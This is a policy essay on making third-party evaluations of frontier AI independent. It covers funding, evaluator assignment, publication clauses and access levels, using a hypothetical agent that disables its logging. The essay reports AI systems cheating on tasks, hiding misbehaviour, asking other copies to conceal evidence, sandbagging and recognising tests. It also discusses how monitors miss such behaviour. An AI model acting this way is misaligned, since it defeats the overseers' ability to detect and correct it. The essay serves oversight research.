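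Repeat checks may be easier in AI than in Gujarat, because a company can store a model version for a second team to test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If each of four companies undergoes ten tests, repeating a random fifth of them means eight extra tests per round. The second team could also rescore the first team's transcripts, which requires no further access to the model. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the checking were certified for a different class of factory and so could not compete for the auditors' business. A university group or a government institute could do the repeat checks for AI. For judgements, such as whether a problem is "significant" or "critical", the second team can show only whether another reader of the same evidence would give the same grade.

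Random assignment is harder in frontier AI because there are only a handful of qualified evaluators, and they specialise. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to take part than the trial needed. A draw among organisations able to judge whether a model schemes against its developer might contain one or two names. But much of the benefit comes from taking the choice away from the company, and that does not require a draw. An administrator could appoint the only suitable evaluator without asking Tarnwick, which would still prevent Tarnwick from shopping around.

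Paying evaluators for accuracy should probably wait, because it requires checking their results against a second measurement that everyone accepts as close to the truth. Few AI evaluations have one. Paying for the number of failures found would be worse, because it would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet around 30 per cent of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year, under either set of rules. An AI company can leave a voluntary programme without any such risk, and if it does, every evaluator loses access to it at once. In a field this small, the evaluators might all soften their reports to keep one large company from leaving.

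### The rules that evaluators and companies follow now

METR refuses company money, which lowers V, but V stays above zero because METR still accepts free access and tokens, the units by which companies measure use of their models. METR needs access to do its work, and it could not easily buy access to an unreleased model at any price.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. Payment never depends on the result. OpenAI argues that outside assessment needs stable funding, which is fair, since a field that only charities pay for will stay small. But OpenAI still decides whom to hire next time, and it keeps a right to approve publications.

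For similar reasons, Apollo Research asks companies to pay a fair market price. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. Outside the evaluation contract, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Apollo published these rules two months before it announced its conversion. They include nothing about two issues that matter more now than they did in 2025: investors in Apollo who also own part of a developer, and the sale of Apollo's monitoring products to a company it evaluates.

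None of these rules is clearly best, because a fee can pay for a larger sample and a longer test, but an unpaid evaluator has less to lose if the company drops it. A common pool could fund evaluations without making any one company the client. Until such a pool exists, each report should state what the evaluator received, including the value of free model use.

### AEF-1, a standard for a single evaluation

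In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation to count as independent. METR staff contributed to it. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions on access, computing, time, autonomy and transparency, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise its rule on shareholdings. The last column applies each condition to Tarnwick.

| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for | What it would mean for Tarnwick |
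|---|---|---|
| Access | At least the freedom to put any query to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings | The minimum would not reveal the logging failure, which occurs on Tarnwick's own servers |
| Computing | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | The evaluator could run fifty long jobs instead of ten |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | Tarnwick could not open the model ten days before release and expect a full evaluation |
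| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Tarnwick could not leave its internal agents out of the scope or choose the milder word |
| Transparency | The evaluator discloses its methods | Readers could see how many jobs the evaluator ran |
| Conflicts of interest | Anyone who holds shares directly in the company, or whose immediate family does, stays out of the evaluation | A former Tarnwick engineer could take part only after selling any shares |

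Analytic autonomy does the most to weaken a veto, because it covers both scope and wording, two of the places where a finding can be lost before publication. The rule on shareholdings is clear and easy to check, but it would not cover an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company or an organisation that depends on the company's credits. The company and the evaluator will also disagree about what counts as "enough" time and computing, so a programme that adopts AEF-1 should set numbers for both before each round, such as six weeks and fifty computing jobs.

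Adan and colleagues point to a larger gap. AEF-1 covers a single evaluation by an evaluator that already has access, but Adan and colleagues also ask whether the evaluator can continue without anyone's permission. An evaluation could meet every condition in the table even if the evaluators knew that a blunt report would end their access. AEF-1 is a good minimum for each round, but it should be combined with a guarantee of future access.

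### Government institutes

A government institute charges no fees and can forbid its staff to own shares, but it still needs the company's cooperation unless the law gives it a right of entry. An institute that exists to test frontier models loses much of its purpose if the companies shut it out, so its V may be as high as METR's.

Few institutes could do the work alone. Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three joint tests published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore and the United Kingdom led parts of all three and ran models each time. The published reports don't show Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them, although Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third. The models tested included Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, so the tests provide little evidence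 about access to unreleased systems.

The main objection to using government institutes as evaluators is political, because a minister may want a national company to succeed or may change what an institute is for. The institutes' own network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused on the science of measurement. Public bodies also face budget cuts and salary caps, which make it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. A programme can reduce the political risk by using institutes from two or more countries, so that no single government controls the result. It can also leave the main evaluation to others and have the institutes repeat a random fifth of the tests, so that they do not have to negotiate their own access to each company.

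### A pooled levy

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then not depend on any single company for payment. But companies that contribute voluntarily can stop, and the Forum is their own industry body.

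Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms, shows that a trust can partly protect a reviewer's independence from the company that funds it. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust that it cannot revoke. Separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early, so Meta cannot dismiss a critic on its own. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

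Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a compulsory levy. They cite as a precedent the US board that oversees company auditors, which collects fees from listed companies and can legally pursue those that do not pay. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose the evaluators and pay them. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block, and part into training new evaluators. The authors' organisations work on AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund, but it would also be open to their competitors.

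A voluntary programme cannot force companies to pay, but it can collect the cost of three rounds in advance and refuse refunds to any company that leaves. A company then can't threaten the evaluator's income by leaving, but it can still withdraw the evaluator's access.

### Assignment by a regulator

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require a firm to have an outside "skilled person" review it. The firm pays, and either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. Appointment by the regulator is the better model for AI, because the alternative lets the company choose its own evaluator.

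Companies can reasonably object that an official may not know which evaluators are competent, or may choose one that works for a rival or is careless with secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an appointment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but would not let it propose a replacement. That seems right, provided the challenge and the decision are made public, because a company with unlimited challenges could object to each evaluator on a short list until it got the one it wanted. Where no regulator has the power to appoint evaluators, companies can agree when they join a programme to accept its administrator's choice.

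### Rotation among evaluators

Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but false reports were still common. Auditors still had an incentive to be lenient because factories chose their next auditor, and a firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. Rotation also means that each new evaluator must learn the company's systems, pass its security checks and earn its engineers' confidence. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not include it.

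Rotation makes more sense when an administrator makes the appointments. Suppose the administrator gives an evaluator a non-renewable three-round term at Tarnwick. In the last round, the evaluator has no future access to Tarnwick to lose, and Tarnwick has no say in the evaluator's next appointment. The incoming evaluator could carry out the repeat checks in that round and so learn the systems before taking over. Four evaluators could rotate among four companies in this way if each could do the whole job. Where only one or two organisations are competent in a subject, the programme would have to let the same evaluator return, and the round register should record how many candidates were eligible.

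## Writing the agreement

An administrator, rather than the company, can choose the evaluator and control the fee, but the evaluator still has to sign a contract with the company before it sees an unreleased model. In November 2025, OpenAI attached excerpts from its agreements with outside testers to a post about external testing. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one template, since the evaluator is the "Supplier" in one passage and the "Researcher" in another. A given evaluator may therefore not have signed all of them.

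### What the published terms allow

Under the first excerpt, evaluators may publish their work if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The excerpt sets no deadline for a decision, lists no grounds for refusal and does not require OpenAI to give reasons. Suppose Tarnwick has copied this clause and receives the draft report about its coding agent. An engineer asks for two weeks to reproduce the logging failure, the press office wants the report to wait until after the launch, and the lawyer who has to sign sees no reason to hurry. They may all intend to allow publication, but the report stays unpublished until the lawyer signs, even if Tarnwick never refuses approval.

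OpenAI also counts the outputs of non-public models as confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovers by using those models. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date on which the evaluator proposes to publish, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. If Tarnwick repairs the logging failure and releases only the repaired version, the outputs of the snapshot that failed remain confidential, even though customers are using a closely related version. The same applies to an agent that Tarnwick runs only on its own servers, and to the versions without safeguards that evaluators need for some tests. If a company responsibly decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the evidence for that decision would also remain confidential under this definition.

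Another definition makes the evaluator's own work product and the contract's terms confidential, and the evaluator may use confidential material only to perform its services for OpenAI. Under the same terms, the evaluator's write-up of Tarnwick's logging failure would be confidential as soon as it was written. If the evaluator later found the same logging tool at another developer, it could not use what it had learned to warn that developer. It also could not tell the public that it needed Tarnwick's approval to publish.

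The last excerpt lifts confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If METR had learned something confidential about GPT-4o just before reporting on that model in August 2024, confidentiality would have ended in August 2026. By then, METR had reported on eight newer OpenAI models, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Trade secrets could stay confidential much longer. In US law, roughly, a fact can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. Tarnwick's lawyers could argue in good faith that the agent's failure rate reveals something about how Tarnwick trains its agents, and the excerpt does not specify who would decide whether they are right.

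The same excerpt exempts results from versions that anyone can use, so an evaluator could repeat its tests after release and publish the new results. This would not work for a failure that, like Tarnwick's, occurs only on the company's own servers.

### The terms since then

METR's notes on its work for OpenAI show that approval requirements were normal both before the post and long after it. In October 2025, METR (2025) reported on its review of experiments in which OpenAI had fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its write-up for review and approval. When METR published its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026), it said in almost identical words that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval.

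The terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident were somewhat better, because the investigators could disclose that something important was missing even if OpenAI had redacted it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut, and a statement on the front page told readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without such a mark.

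OpenAI used the power fairly heavily. The private version of the report had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change that report's tone. These terms applied to one investigation into one incident and may not carry over to routine tests before a release.

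Other evaluators have had some freedom to publish. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it has released reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. Readers of such a report don't have to rely on the company's summary, although the evaluator may still have needed permission to publish it.

### How OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report

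In its evaluation of GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, METR thought it very unlikely that modest further development of such models would lead to the automation of AI research or to rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires resources and evades shutdown on its own. Part of the evidence was that GPT-5 completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes.

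The rest of the evidence included OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". METR reported that these answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR's published summary of the answers for the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes OpenAI's statements that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results. METR assumed that these statements were true and did not verify them.

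OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, and Sato wrote that the resulting redactions changed neither METR's conclusions nor its tone. That is easy to believe about the cuts to the longer reasoning extracts and to the context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. The cuts to the checklist matter more, because METR's confidence depended partly on what OpenAI had promised, and readers who see only a summary cannot judge how firm those promises were.

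In its notes on the two later models, METR explained why its conclusions survive such reviews. It had "an informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving conclusions about risk. It made no changes that it considered problematic, and it was free to publish whatever depended only on public access. But METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

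OpenAI could have vetoed METR's conclusions but chose not to. There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerates unfavourable findings. The GPT-5.6 Sol report disclosed that METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. But METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so the report gave OpenAI no reason to delay the launch. Outsiders can't know how OpenAI would treat a conclusion that did give it a reason to delay, because a successful veto under these terms would probably stay secret.

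Deeper access under the same contract gives an evaluator better evidence, but it also gives the company a legal right to block more of the evaluator's conclusions, because more of them rely on non-public information. Anyone can repeat a capability test on a released model, but a judgement about internal incidents or raw reasoning depends almost entirely on non-public information.

### An approval clause in use

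Informal assurances about such clauses have failed before. In 1987, Flint Laboratories, maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three competing preparations. Rennie (1997), a deputy editor of JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published the study, tells the story from the journal's side in *Thyroid Storm*. Flint and Dong both expected Synthroid to come out ahead. In May 1988 she signed a contract under which her data were confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent". She thought the clause was routine, and university lawyers later reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication.

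By the end of 1990, Dong had found that all four preparations were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone to the body at much the same rate and in the same amount. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of faults, including failures to follow procedures that weren't in the protocol. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong and her colleagues made many changes to satisfy Boots, and JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994. On 13 January 1995, twelve days before it was due to appear, she withdrew it because the university had told her it would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

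Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and BASF was about to buy Boots' drug business for $1.4 billion. Dong's team estimated that patients could save $356 million a year by switching. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), that estimate assumed only half of all prescriptions would change. While her paper was blocked, company employees published her data without crediting her team and drew the opposite conclusion. The company relented in November 1996, after a Wall Street Journal exposé and a letter in which the FDA concluded that the company had misbranded Synthroid. JAMA published the original paper in April 1997, more than six years after the results came in.

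Boots never went to court and denied threatening to. Its president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put patients at risk, and he may have believed it. The university could have asked a judge whether the clause was enforceable, but the researchers feared a long case in which they might have to defend themselves alone. Any friendly understanding with the people at Flint in 1988 would have helped little by then, because the drug had changed owners twice. METR's understanding with OpenAI could lapse in the same way if the lawyers or the owners changed.

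Clauses like Dong's were common, though Rennie calls the case extreme. He cites a study of university-industry research centres in which 35 per cent of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication and 53 per cent let it delay one. In a survey of about 2,100 life scientists, almost a fifth reported delays of more than six months, and 28 per cent of those, or about one in twenty of all the scientists surveyed, said one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether the sponsors or the scientists had wanted the delay.

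### What a company needs to check

OpenAI says it approves evaluators' publications to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. It says non-disclosure agreements make it possible to share confidential information with evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum also wants evaluators to follow confidentiality agreements and receive only the information they need, and it wants training data and model weights protected. It warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people defeat them. The Forum proposes no rule on who may publish, and it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

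A company with listed shares has to consider securities law, which neither OpenAI nor the Forum mentions here. A damaging report could move the share price, and the company might have to correct what it has told investors.

All these concerns are legitimate, but only some of them require a power to stop anything.

| Concern | What the company fears | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report contains a mistake | Notice, and space for a reply beside the report |
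| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how the company trains its models | Power to remove the particular facts |
| Hazardous detail | Attackers learn how to get past a safeguard | Power to remove the particular facts, or a short delay for repairs |
| Securities law | Some investors hear the news before others | Notice of the date, secrecy until then, and a ban on trading by the evaluator's staff |

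Evaluators need the company's help to get facts right. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and METR based its report on results collected after the warning. Wijk and colleagues learned only on their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was an agent's name rather than a stage in a project. In both cases, information from OpenAI was enough to correct the work. A right of approval would only have let OpenAI decide whether the corrected version could appear, and Boots showed how a company with that power can use complaints about accuracy to block publication.

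A reply after publication can't undo the leak of a trade secret or of instructions for misuse, so the company needs to be able to block those particular facts before publication. The evaluator will often agree. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency except for sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and insights into defeating safeguards. The statement that an agent switches off its logging in 8 per cent of long jobs contains no such details.

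Occasionally, publishing even an evaluator's conclusion is dangerous. An evaluator might find that a simple trick defeats a safeguard on a model already on sale, and announcing this would invite people to look for the trick. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publish. The same rule would let a developer delay the publication of a dangerous conclusion but not prevent it.

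### Replacement terms

An agreement can meet all these concerns without an approval clause. The terms below are for Tarnwick, and the numbers in them are suggestions.

The evaluator sends Tarnwick the complete draft fourteen days before publication and considers its comments, but does not need Tarnwick's consent to publish its conclusions. The University of California had a comparable rule in Dong's time, giving sponsors at most 30 days to comment and another 60 if a patent application was being filed. AI companies can respond faster. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on 14 November 2025 and published the report five days later. A fixed notice period prevents Tarnwick from delaying publication indefinitely by withholding its signature. Tarnwick could still raise a large number of objections, as Boots did, so new comments should not restart the notice period.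 If the evaluator rewrites a passage, Tarnwick gets three more days to review that passage only.

Tarnwick may request a cut only if the words would reveal a trade secret, materially help someone who wants to cause serious harm, or expose personal data or information that a third party supplied in confidence. Tarnwick must mark the exact words and give the reason. This is much narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything in an investigation of a company's internal affairs.

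The list will not work unless the definition of confidential information changes too. If that definition still covers the evaluator's work product, Tarnwick can remove any finding. Tarnwick might also interpret "trade secret" broadly. The agreement should therefore specify what Tarnwick can never remove: the existence and terms of the engagement, the dates, the access, the number of runs, the failure rates, and the evaluator's grades and conclusions. Tarnwick could then conceal which internal tool the agent had disabled, but it could not replace "8 per cent of long jobs" with "sometimes".

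Some material will still need Tarnwick's consent, such as verbatim reasoning from the model or the description of an unannounced product. If Tarnwick does not answer within the fourteen days, the evaluator may treat its silence as consent. Without this rule, Tarnwick could hold up the report by not replying. The risk is that a real secret could get out because the one lawyer who would have spotted it was on holiday. Two named contacts and a reminder on day ten should make that rare. A company that wants to stall can object to the whole text on day thirteen, but an objection would count only if it marked the words at issue and gave a listed reason.

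The evaluator's right to publish begins with the first test and continues if Tarnwick leaves the programme, ends the contract or changes owner. The evaluator may also keep its notes and results, because it could not make use of that right if it had to delete the evidence. Tarnwick can still cut the work short by leaving, but it cannot prevent the evaluator from publishing the results so far. Suppose it leaves after 20 of the 50 planned jobs, and the agent has disabled its logs in two of them. The evaluator can publish a failure rate of 10 per cent, but with so few jobs the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 32 per cent. The report should give that range and the date Tarnwick withdrew.

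OpenAI's last excerpt permits a disclosure that the law or a court requires, and even then the evaluator must try to limit it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A voluntary warning to a regulator does not qualify. US law protects some people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, regardless of their contracts, but a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. Tarnwick's agreement should let the evaluator take evidence of a serious risk, including trade secrets, to named public bodies in confidence and without telling Tarnwick first. Tarnwick might respond by showing the evaluator less, but it would have less excuse to do so if the agreement named only bodies with a legal duty to protect business secrets. The regulator may still have no power to act on the evidence.

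A guarantee of future access already protects the evaluator from the heaviest punishment for a blunt report. The agreement should also ban smaller forms of retaliation, such as cancelled credits, legal threats or exclusion from tests of the next product. Because motives are hard to prove, Tarnwick should have to justify any cut it makes to access within a year of an unfavourable report. These terms would not stop it from answering emails slowly or sending its least helpful engineer.

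The ban also would not bind other companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A promise from OpenAI alone could not have removed that worry. The same clause signed by every company in the programme would help more.

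Finally, the contract names an arbiter before testing begins. The programme's administrator appoints the arbiter, who must be able to understand the full text and have secure access to it. The arbiter decides within five working days whether a requested cut fits the closed list. Meanwhile, the report comes out on time with the disputed words masked. The arbiter does not rule on whether the evaluator's conclusions are correct. Dong and her colleagues had no neutral judge except a court, and they were afraid to go to court.

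Tarnwick could still sue, and even a small non-profit with a good case might give in to a threat from a much richer company. The agreement should therefore bar claims for damages over anything the evaluator publishes in good faith under these terms, and the programme's common fund should pay for the evaluator's defence.

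## Getting enough access for a clean result to mean something

An evaluator that can publish whatever it finds may still find nothing, because the company decides what the evaluator can examine. Tarnwick could agree to every term above, give the evaluator five days with last month's model, and receive an honest, clean report from which readers learn very little.

### What a company can hold back

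The people who tested GPT-4 in 2023 never saw the version that OpenAI released. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. A developer can provide an older version in good faith, because training continues until shortly before launch and an evaluator that wants several weeks has to start on an unfinished model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change so much in the 20 working days before its release that the test results no longer apply to it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing mainly on the early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

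Evaluators often get less time than that. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they must rely on existing tests and usually cannot build new ones or rerun those that failed. Nobody has a ready-made test for whether Tarnwick's agent switches off Tarnwick's logging, so the evaluator might spend its whole week writing one.

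If the company leaves its safeguards on, a dangerous request produces a refusal, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to comply or the safeguards stopped it. The difference matters because anyone who later gets past the safeguards can use whatever abilities the model has. Evaluators therefore need access to the model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and with safeguards to measure how well they work.

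Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies often hide this text from ordinary users. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a result. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. But an evaluator that saw only whether the model passed each task would have missed the cheating and reported the estimate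 of more than 270 hours.

Internal records are the hardest form of access to replace with more testing. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. In some of them, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator with an ordinary connection might never have seen this. The choice of records also matters. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. A company that chooses the dates can leave out the week in which the trouble began, even unintentionally.

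The behaviour under investigation may also leave records incomplete. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect agent-logging tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Tarnwick's logs would contain little about the jobs in which the agent had switched logging off. To find jobs with missing or broken logs, the evaluator would need a separate list of every job the servers had started.

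### How many runs a clean result needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, each run has a chance of 1 − p of showing nothing. With n independent runs, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the behaviour occurs | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of runs | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% of runs | 39% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
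| 0.1% of runs | 5% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Fifty long jobs would almost certainly reveal Tarnwick's 8 per cent failure, but they would more often than not miss a failure that occurred in 1 per cent of jobs. Even a hundred jobs would miss the rarer failure more than a third of the time.

The same formula shows which rates a clean result rules out. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. After 50 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour occurs in less than about 6 per cent of runs, and after 300, in less than about 1 per cent. If Tarnwick's agents do 20,000 long jobs a month, a rate just under 1 per cent could still mean nearly 200 unlogged jobs every month. Evaluators should therefore report the highest rate that a clean result leaves open, not only that they "observed no instances".

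These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of runs because one type of task in a hundred always triggers it. An evaluator that runs ten types of task thirty times each completes 300 runs but has only about a 10 per cent chance of including the type that triggers the behaviour. Adding more types of task would help far more than repeating the same ones.

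The formula also holds only if the evaluator notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. If poor records cause the evaluator to miss half the cases, a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs shows up in only 0.5 per cent, and the chance of finding it in 300 runs falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If the evaluator cannot see whether logging was on, the chance is zero, however many jobs it runs.

### When the model recognises the test

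A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of p in real use, and the model recognises the test and avoids the behaviour in a share r of test runs, the evaluator sees it at a rate of p(1 − r). If p is 1 per cent and r is 0.9, the rate under test is 0.1 per cent, and 300 runs would have only a 26 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. Ten times as many runs would make up for this, but no number of runs would be enough if r were 1. The evaluator rarely knows r, so it cannot use a clean test to set a limit on how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

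METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, though this does not establish that the model behaved better for METR than for anyone else. METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It concludes that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. In its current proposal for assessing such risks, METR asks developers to help it examine whether training may have suppressed the evidence of worse misalignment.

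Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, causes a related problem for tests of ability, because they assume that the model is trying. A model that deliberately fails a dangerous task will still fail it on the three-hundredth run, and the evaluator will record a weakness that does not exist.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for sandbagging by checking whether the results fitted earlier trends and other benchmarks, and by reading the model's reasoning. It found no evidence of sandbagging, but called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be. With deeper access, an evaluator can also fine-tune the model on the task, which may bring out an ability the model had not shown. The evaluator can also examine the model's internal signals, which researchers have used with some success to detect sandbagging in open-weight models. None of these checks establishes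 the value of r, but several that agree are better evidence than many identical runs.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and AEF-1 for enough to assess the system, but neither specifies which kind of access is needed when. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap by defining three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate needs, because none can fully replace another. For example, an evaluator who knows exactly what went into the training data may still miss a hidden behaviour if they can only send the model questions.

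| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a clean report could claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs and reasoning; use earlier versions and one without safety training; turn filters on and off | The model's standing instructions and tools, outlines of the training data, the company's statements about its own tests, details of its safeguards | At least 20 working days | Basic tests found no obvious problem |
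| AL2 | Fine-tune the model; see how likely it thinks each next word is; control how it picks words; see how the filters respond | Tool configurations, settings in use, the methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | Determined attempts to bring out the behaviour failed |
| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal signals; choose the objective for further training; test the filters separately | Detailed contents of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal test reports, staff access rules | More than 20 working days | Inspection of the model's inner workings and of the company's own test reports also found no problem |

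The last column rephrases the authors' descriptions as a report might. They recommend AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in ability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result. They think companies can provide AL2 today. They know of no outside evaluator that has had full access to the inside of a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests on experiments with open models.

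AL2 lets the evaluator read the probability the model gives each possible next word, which can save a great deal of testing. Suppose that at a certain point in a job, Tarnwick's agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beginning the command that turns off logging. The evaluator would need to sample about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, but can read the 0.1 per cent directly from the probabilities. This works only at points the evaluator has thought to examine, and a long job has thousands of points. Companies also have a reason to hesitate to give this access, because the probabilities can reveal the model's size and design.

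The paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests, yet gives it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. The levels are also based on public information, so actual practice may differ. They were written for tests of dangerous capabilities, and even AL3, the deepest level, does not list the logs of agents working inside the company, which is the larger omission for Tarnwick. An evaluator with AL3 access could still miss the logging failure. A programme that covers internal use has to add those logs separately.

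### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with deep access can still be misled. Tarnwick could let the evaluator read every internal signal of a model that Tarnwick doesn't use. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. That confidence depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What it requires | What claim it can support |
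|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, provided the company's information was right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | The company's risks as a whole, with fewer conditions attached |
| AAL-3 | Scrutiny of the full range of systems and processes, with few assumptions taken for granted | The whole company, with little dependence on its word |
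| AAL-4 | Enough independent verification to detect serious deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that mattered |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots. So for now, no evaluator can truthfully claim to have ruled out deception by the company, and readers should distrust any report that implies otherwise. They also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when any of them stops being true. For Tarnwick, those assumptions would include the model version and the logging software.

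AAL-2 looks attainable because companies have already allowed parts of it. For a review in early 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had at Anthropic. Each exercise covered only part of one company's practices.

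### Checking what the company supplies

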